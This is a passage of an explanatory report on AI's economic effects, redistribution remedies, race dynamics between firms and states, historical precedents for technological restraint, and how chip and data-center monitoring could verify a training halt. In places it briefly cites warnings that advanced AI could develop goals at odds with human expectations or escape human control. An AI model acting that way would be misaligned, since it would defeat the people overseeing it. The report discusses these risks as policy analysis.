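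In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replies that a labor share near zero is a "knife-edge" case. It requires either that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or that capital keeps earning enough to attract new savings, however much of it already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet by making last year's chips obsolete. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return on top, new machines have to yield more than 33 percent a year forever. Otherwise capital stops accumulating, perhaps when it receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

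Albrecht is persuasive about the endpoint, but workers could lose a great deal long before then. If labor's share of output fell from 60 to 25 percent, output would have to grow to 2.4 times its original level to keep total wages the same.

### Countries with little AI or few chips

Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment and methods that make their underused labor more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once machines can replace that labor. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Some countries could sell energy instead, and American companies are already building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

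A country that rents foreign AI gets cheap services, but it has to pay for them with exports, and machines elsewhere may take over the call-center work or sewing it used to sell. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that this division already exists, with insecure data work concentrated in the Global South while a few companies in the North capture the value.

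*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that inequality within a country can fall when AI profits go abroad, because no resident receives them. Inequality statistics could therefore fail to show that the country is poorer.

### Things that machines can't multiply

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists land, energy, minerals, human attention, care, legitimacy and positional goods among the things that may stay scarce. Positional goods are those whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have.

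Robots could build taller and cheaper homes in central London, but they couldn't add land there. If everyone's income doubled and people spent the same share of it on that land, its price would double too. The supply of raw materials is less fixed, because mining can expand, though slowly. O'Neill and colleagues warn that greater efficiency often leads people to produce and consume more, and they favor legal caps on resource use. Such caps would keep materials scarce even if machines could extract more.

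Status is scarce by definition, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Attention is scarce because people have only so many waking hours. Parents who want a human tutor for their child will still have to pay for the tutor's time, which could keep some wages high.

Political power is scarce because one group's control of a law or an army limits everyone else's. Workers have had influence partly because employers and states needed them. Trammell and Patel note that a ruling elite with robot soldiers could suppress a revolt without popular support. They think democracy could survive if ordinary people kept some other form of power, such as the ability to cause destruction, but that would be a dangerous foundation.

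In an article for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting needs people still have, so technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the labor needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of UK GDP, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while value shifts to human relationships and perhaps to handmade things.

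Her examples are better evidence against explosive GDP growth than against abundance. Light became abundant, and people spent the savings on things that other people made. If machines can make those things too, growth can continue until people mostly want things that only a person can provide or things in fixed supply.

### What a tax could pay each person

Suppose the US government added a 20 percent tax on capital income and divided the revenue equally. The economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year for about 340 million people. If capital receives 40 percent of that, and two-fifths of capital's income goes to replacing worn-out equipment, $7.2 trillion is left to tax. The tax raises $1.44 trillion, or about $4,200 per person. Here is the same calculation for larger economies, in today's prices and with the same population:

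| US output | Capital's share | Income left to tax | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 40% | $7.2 trillion | $4,200 |
| $60 trillion | 60% | $21.6 trillion | $12,700 |
| $300 trillion | 80% | $144 trillion | $85,000 |

With output doubled, each person would receive about $12,700 a year. A family of four would get about $51,000, but a single person who lost a good job would still be much poorer. The payments would be smaller if the tax shrank the economy. If owners moved a quarter of the taxable capital abroad, or never built it, each person would receive about $9,500.

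Taxing AI companies alone would raise far less at present. Even if the government took all of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, each American would get about $200 a year.

### Comparing the remedies

The costs below are illustrations. The first three rows use the economy with doubled output.

| Remedy | How it works | Illustrative cost or revenue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
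| Universal basic income | The government pays everyone the same amount | Costs $4.3 trillion a year at $12,700 each | Needs a tax base that grows with the economy |
| Shares in a public fund | Everyone holds a stake that pays dividends | Needs an $86 trillion fund for the same payment, at a 5% payout | Someone has to supply the shares |
| Tax on capital or compute | The government takes part of the owners' income | Raises $4.3 trillion a year at 20% | Owners may leave or invest less |
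| Wage insurance | The government tops up pay after a move to a worse job | Costs $10,000 a year if it covers half of a drop from $60,000 to $40,000 | Useless if there are no other jobs |
| Job guarantee | The government hires anyone who wants work | Costs $600 billion a year for 10 million jobs at $60,000 each | Needs enough useful work for people |

Growiec and colleagues favor public shares, or a basic income that rises with capital income. People shouldn't be able to sell the shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Basic income trials have generally found little reduction in work. But no country has adopted a basic income permanently, and people in a trial may not give up a career for a payment that ends after a few years.

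Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on each token that AI generates to become a poor source of revenue. Software is easy to copy, so they think most income will eventually go to the hardware that runs it. Taxes on chips and robots would therefore keep raising revenue for longer. They also discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for governments to auction permits to build robots and compute, then pay out the revenue as a dividend. Owners would pay before building, which would make evasion harder.

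Albrecht objects that capital taxes hurt workers. If savers insist on the same return after tax, companies build fewer machines and wages fall. In the extreme case where savers won't accept any lower return, workers eventually lose more in wages than the tax raises, so giving them the revenue doesn't compensate them. This is a serious problem while wages depend on investment. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, once machines can do everything, wages no longer depend on the amount of capital, and the tax slows growth instead. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth, but think countries would have to coordinate their taxes because robot factories could be built almost anywhere.

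A steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, but it takes a larger share of income from the poor unless governments design it to be progressive. Land is a good thing to tax because it can't move abroad, but a land tax can't pay for everything. If natural resources earned 5 percent of income in the doubled economy, taxing away all of that income would provide only $8,800 per person.

Wage insurance is a much less expensive option for milder disruption. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework cites US evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim fewer benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

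### What Anthropic offers and what it stands to gain

In its framework for the United States, Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it wants to expand government-seeded investment accounts toward covering everyone, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow the displacement of workers, as long as they apply to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider basic income, public wealth funds, levies on AI use, and more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching, though it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case.

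Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but doesn't name an amount. It also stands to benefit from the policies it supports most firmly. Investment accounts that held AI shares would give millions of voters a reason to want AI companies to prosper, and the government would pay for wage insurance. But Anthropic also includes levies on tokens or compute as options, and those would cost it money directly.

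The framework's greater weakness is its timing. Anthropic argues that investment accounts must start early because they take years to grow, yet it would delay the largest transfers until unemployment reaches record levels. By then, the owners of capital could have much more money and political influence to resist those transfers.

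## Why companies and states keep racing

The wealth AI might bring is a reason to hurry. Many people building frontier models think development is moving too fast, but each expects to lose out by slowing down alone.

### What each group stands to lose

A frontier company has to grow quickly to pay for what it has already ordered. Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its yearly revenue, and its customers can move to OpenAI or Google when either has a better model. If Anthropic alone stopped training for a year, it would lose sales and still owe the money. A pause that bound every company would cost each much less, since none could overtake the others during it and all would save on training. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

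An employee who quits over safety usually expects the company to hire someone else. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares, which gain value when the next model succeeds. Beliefs matter too. Jordan Schneider, editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that science fiction about a utopia after artificial general intelligence (AGI) has deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. Other employees are frightened. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter on pacing, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

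Even savers and politicians with no opinion about superintelligence have a reason to fear a halt to AI development, because it could lower stock prices. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI and that a record third of the country's wealth depends on stocks. If AI-related shares lost half their value, Americans would lose nearly 7 percent of their wealth.

Governments also race for military reasons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). President Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The strongest version of this view is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, including the power to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Matt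 Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. But the fear could be dangerous even if it is mistaken, because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may strike early in a crisis.

### A race between two players

Suppose two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose to race or to slow down. The prize is worth 100. They share it if they make the same choice, and a lone racer takes all of it. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each player loses D. A player's expected payoff is:

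(1 − chance of disaster) × share of the prize − chance of disaster × D

| Choices | Chance of disaster | Payoff if D is 100 | Payoff if D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5% | 42.5 | −2.5 |
| One races: the racer | 22% | 56 | −142 |
| One races: its rival | 22% | −22 | −220 |
| Both race | 25% | 12.5 | −212.5 |

With D at 100, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 56 rather than 42.5 if the rival slows down, and 12.5 rather than −22 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 12.5 each, although they would get 42.5 each if both slowed down.

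When D is 1,000, a player whose rival slows down does far better by slowing down too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a player whose rival races gets −212.5 by racing and −220 by slowing down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a deer but can each catch a hare alone.

How much the hunters need to trust each other depends on D. With D at 1,000, slowing down is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also slow down is more than about 5 percent. With D at 300, that chance has to be more than 58 percent.

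The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when D, the damage from a disaster, passes about 179. Above 1,250, each player does best to slow down even if the other races. The players' choices depend only on the ratio of D to the prize, so halving the prize has the same effect on them as doubling D. The 1,250 threshold is so high because a second racer adds only 3 percentage points to the risk. If the chance of disaster were 35 percent when both raced, the threshold would fall to 250.

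For a given prize and given odds, the players' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are playing. One skeptic can be enough to start a race. Suppose one player estimates the danger, D, at 1,000 but knows that the other estimates it at 100. The first player expects the second to race regardless, so the first player's best choice is to race too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where one state is ahead and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It also finds a case in which the leader slows down for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, but accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Two of the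 paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

Diplomacy could also change the game's payoffs without changing anyone's view of AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that cooperation builds trust and may lower the risk of war, which raises the value of mutual restraint enough to make the race a stag hunt.

### When rivals can respond to each other

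Real companies choose their speed repeatedly and can react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up, even without a law or treaty. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last.

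These firms tolerate a lot of danger because they count only their own lost profits. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety then costs each firm about 5 percentage points of profit growth. The firms are better off slowing down only if the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 5 percent a year. The risk may have to be higher still for firms to hold back on their own, because a firm gains more by advancing alone than alongside its rival.

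Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its capabilities until release, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic's internal model in November was well ahead of Fable 5.2. In the extreme case, a country could gain a decisive advantage in secret, leaving its rival no way to punish the cheating. This weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence, where each side can retaliate. But the argument assumes that the advantage would be decisive and that the winner could control what it had built.

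### The number of racers and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI affects the chance of disaster. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

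The result also depends on what they call enmity. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At half enmity, it considers a rival's success halfway between a disaster and its own success. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if capability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution:

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
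|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. In the first row, this is because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, which is less likely with more competitors. But if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

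In the older model, knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about openness because their firms can respond when a rival speeds up, whereas the teams in the older model choose only once. Openness therefore helps if it lets rivals respond to each other, but can do harm if it only shows them how close the race is.

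When all capabilities are public, the winner can be only as careful as its lead allows. Leopold Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning in 2024 to argue that the United States should race hard, because it could later spend part of "a healthy lead" on safety. But no single company holds America's lead over China, which VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, puts at about half a year. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch's index in October, so neither could spend that half-year on safety without the risk that the other would overtake it.

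### Is the technology unstoppable?

Some developers think these incentives make the outcome certain. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and two of them also made the case for explosive growth.

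Barnett and colleagues base their argument on simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. From these cases, Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available.

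They then explain why some bans have worked. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. Human cloning appears to be a real exception, but cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage. AI would raise productivity in almost every industry, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

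The examples of aluminum and the telephone show that no single inventor was indispensable, but they are weak evidence about bans because nobody was trying to stop either one. A frontier model also takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so it is much harder to build unnoticed than a telephone. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can delay a technology, which is all a temporary pause requires. In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Drago replies that people can still influence which technologies come first.

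Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, questions whether coordination is very difficult. In "An easy coordination problem", she notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, yet seem to submit to the race. She asks what would prevent people this rich, powerful and good at getting things done from agreeing to pause and bringing in the others they need, including China's leader. She sees no reason to assume that he would refuse to talk or would build AI regardless of the danger to his own country.

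These executives have less freedom than her question implies, though it usefully challenges people who treat "arms race" as a full explanation. Most depend on boards and investors who expect progress and could withdraw support from a leader who gave it up. Meta and the Chinese companies would also have to join, or they could take the lead. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 and the other three backed him, but by early December they had not agreed on terms.

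Predictions of unstoppable technology are much older than AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace them to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in the 1900s. Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge added that competition would make people stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first.

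Adams's mistake doesn't refute today's forecasts, which rest on different evidence. The stronger criticism from Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, is that believing in inevitability creates pressure to be first. In the two-player game, a player who is certain that the rival will race does best by racing, even with D at 1,000. If both players are certain, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof of having been right.

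### Whether China is racing toward the same goal

Americans who argue for racing usually assume that China wants superintelligence as much as the United States does. The evidence of this is stronger for Chinese companies than for the Chinese government.

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, and officials want it in use across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei. He says the leadership worries most about AI turning against the regime. Sheehan says China's leaders care about AI more than any other technology, but treat it as a tool for many industries and don't judge every advance by whether AGI is near. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes competition in other areas, including robots, self-driving cars and AI agents on phones.

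Several Chinese companies have goals much closer to those of their American rivals. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, and Moonshot states the same aim. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies set out a path toward self-improving AI (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

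Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Founders have a reason to sound ambitious to investors, and a government could leave a military program out of its published plans. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, and many Chinese researchers expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

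Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work in alignment and security. If they also depend on American methods to improve capabilities, an American slowdown would slow them too, at least until they caught up.

If China's leaders expect to gain less from superintelligence, it would take less fear of disaster for them to prefer restraint. There are signs that this fear is growing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's own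 view rather than a change of policy.

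## Technologies that were stopped or restrained

Scientists and governments have stopped or restricted several technologies, some of them for decades. These cases are a partial test of the claim that nobody gives up a valuable technology. Restraint has lasted longest where the technology was worth little to those who gave it up, or where a substitute existed. Attempts to restrain weapons have had much more mixed results.

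### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Berg shelved the experiment in 1971 after a colleague warned him of the danger (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

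In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) or to the DNA of other viruses. Other genetic research continued. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume the work under strict rules, though a few prominent participants objected.

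In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States, issued rules that matched precautions to risk. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The agency could withhold funding from anyone who broke the rules. Nobody inspected laboratories during the earlier moratorium, but scientists complied because the field was small and they cared what their colleagues thought.

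The library's claim of universal compliance can only be true of open science. The Soviet Union had set up a secret organization for biological weapons research in 1973, and no outsider could have known what its laboratories were doing.

Commercial interests soon strained the arrangement. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

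Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubts that the same approach would work where economic self-interest is strong. He also writes that hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments have led to no documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore guarded against a danger that turned out to be minimal, but it delayed research by only a few months.

### Human cloning and mirror bacteria

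Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and many countries then outlawed doing the same with people. Nearly all governments opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed over whether to allow cloned embryos for research. In 2005, after four years of argument, the UN General Assembly adopted only a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *U.N. Divided* (2005).

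Thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, even though no international body inspects fertility clinics. But few people wanted to clone anyone. Supporters mainly cite reproductive freedom and infertility, according to *The global governance of human cloning*, and infertile couples can already use donated eggs or sperm. Cloning is good evidence that a ban can last without a treaty when hardly anyone wants the technology, but it is little help in judging whether AI can be halted.

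Restraint on mirror bacteria is more recent. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread and kill people, animals and crops.

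Some of those scientists had worked toward mirror bacteria themselves. Two of them write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research with that goal has stopped. They gave up little by stopping. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) says that the clearest benefit of mirror bacteria would be making mirror molecules for medicines, and that chemists can already make these molecules by conventional methods.

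This restraint hasn't really been tested, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. Scientists already disagree. Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues report in *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) that most participants at a meeting of Japanese cell researchers had no objection to creating mirror cells as long as they were controllable, and that most resisted limits that might cover their own work. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for the danger is weak (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

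In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States commit to not building mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. That makes sense if the danger is as great as they fear. When the possible damage is large enough compared with the prize, each side in the two-player race described earlier does best to hold back, whatever its rival does.

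### Treaties on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development and production of biological weapons. It has no formal system for checking compliance. The United States had already ended its offensive program in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary.

The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it signed the convention while starting a massive expansion of its biological program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and had about 40 facilities, according to the federation's *Biopreparat*. Outsiders learned the full extent only after two senior insiders defected, in 1989 and 1992. They revealed that the Soviet military had mass-produced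 smallpox as a weapon, according to the University of Kent's *Biopreparat*. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute was therefore not enough to make the Soviet Union comply with an agreement that nobody could check.

Rivals have done better at limiting nuclear tests, because explosions are hard to hide. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The moratorium held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since, but nuclear powers later carried out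 more than a thousand underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but didn't stop countries from developing new weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and commits the other members not to acquire them. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and international inspectors check that they don't divert it to weapons. Many of them also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, which partly substitutes for having their own. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared there might be by the 1970s. But the leading powers kept their weapons, and a similar treaty on AI would let the United States and China continue while keeping newcomers out.

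### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a lasting ban on a profitable technology. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, because they destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have ended almost all CFC production.

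The Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs succeeded largely because chemical companies could make and sell replacements. Poorer countries also got extra time and money to comply, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

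A complete ban on AI would have no such substitute, while a halt to training stronger models would have a partial one, because people could keep using existing models. Those models would provide much of the near-term economic benefit, but they wouldn't reassure a government that feared a rival was secretly building something better.

### What a list of successes leaves out

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is a wider collection of cases. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, looks for technologies that someone could have expected to gain from but gave up because of harm to others or similar concerns. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three:

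- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants under construction, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.
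- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner. The first such trial took place only after several vaccines had won approval by the usual route.

These cases show that people sometimes forgo enormous benefits. However, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it is unclear who could have captured those benefits, and this is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker may have had little to gain from finishing a month earlier, because demand would still have been there a month later. AI companies charge their customers directly, so they face a much stronger temptation.

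AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming and asking other people for examples of restraint. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more that it hasn't investigated, including CFCs, airships and fracking. Such examples can disprove the claim that restraint never works, but they can't show how often it works, because that would require counting the failures too. Barnett and colleagues' examples of simultaneous invention have the opposite bias, since they include only technologies that were developed.

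Some failures also stay hidden for years. In 1975, a list of successes could reasonably have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because its failure was not yet known. Other failures come suddenly, as with geoengineering, which climate scientists treated as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke with the custom in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than 20-fold.

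AI Impacts looks for cases in which the harm would fall mainly on people other than the technology's developers. This bias makes restraint on AI look harder than it may be, because AI developers would be among the victims if advanced AI escaped human control. Those who believe in this danger therefore have a selfish reason for caution.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Profit at stake | Military value | Who can build it | Visibility | Ease of copying |
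|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small at first | Little recognized | Many laboratories | Low, but scientists published | Easy with training |
| Human cloning | Small | Almost none | Specialist laboratories | Low | Hard |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Doubtful | Nobody yet | Low | Easy once one exists |
| Biological weapons | None | Moderate | Many states | Very low | Fairly easy |
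| Nuclear weapons | Small | Very high | Nine states have them | High for tests and large plants | Hard |
| CFCs | Large, but replaceable | Small | Many chemical companies | High in the atmosphere | Easy |
| Frontier AI | Very large | High | A few companies | High for data centers, low for their use | Hard to train, easy to copy |

AI has more profit at stake than any of the other technologies in this section, and only nuclear weapons have clearly greater military value. But AI is easier to restrain in that few organizations can train a frontier model, and they need very large facilities to do it. However, a trained model is a file, so anyone who steals it can copy it at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a uranium enrichment plant.

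The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that nuclear arms control is a poor guide to enforcing limits on AI, because inspectors can't examine a model the way they examine centrifuges. AI Impacts adds that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, posed the same problem because its forbidden work could pass for ordinary medicine. The problem is less severe for AI as long as training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which inspectors could count.

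AI also changes much faster than the technologies diplomats have dealt with before. The Biological Weapons Convention took three years from signing to entry into force. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year, it will fall more than 200-fold in that time. A treaty with a fixed limit on training compute could be out of date before it took effect.

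A lasting ban on AI would also have to succeed more completely than most of these restrictions. A world with nine nuclear-armed states is much better than one with 25, and a little illegal CFC production does limited damage. But if a single superintelligent system could cause a global catastrophe, one developer evading the ban would be enough to create that risk.

The precedents for a lasting ban on AI are weak. CFCs had substitutes, and the cloning ban had few opponents. Nuclear non-proliferation is a precedent for lasting limits on who may have a technology, but not for a halt by those who already lead. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of relying on promises alone. Restraint on mirror bacteria is not yet a precedent for a pause or a ban, because no one is able to build them.

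The case for a short pause is stronger. The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that a small group of experts can stop risky work quickly if they know what would let them resume. Little money was at stake, though, so the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a closer match to AI. Military rivals kept to it for nearly three years without a treaty, at the height of the Cold War. At the recent pace of progress, AI time horizons would triple in just the seven months that the geneticists waited.

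The nuclear test moratorium also shows how one side can use a pause to get ahead. The Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests before announcing that it would resume testing, and the United States had to catch up. An AI developer could likewise spend a pause buying chips and improving its methods, then start a much larger training run the day the pause ended.

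## How a halt could be checked and enforced

No government will stop training stronger models for long if it suspects a rival is secretly continuing. Ideas and code leave few physical traces, so inspectors would have to start with chips, which come from a few companies and use a lot of electricity.

### From the chip factory to the data center

Inspectors at a small number of factories could record nearly every new AI chip, but they would also need access to China's growing chip industry. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC uses to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. This account of the supply chain comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation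 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt.

Large data centers are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 AI chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminum smelters, which need similar power lines, to check that nobody has turned one into a data center.

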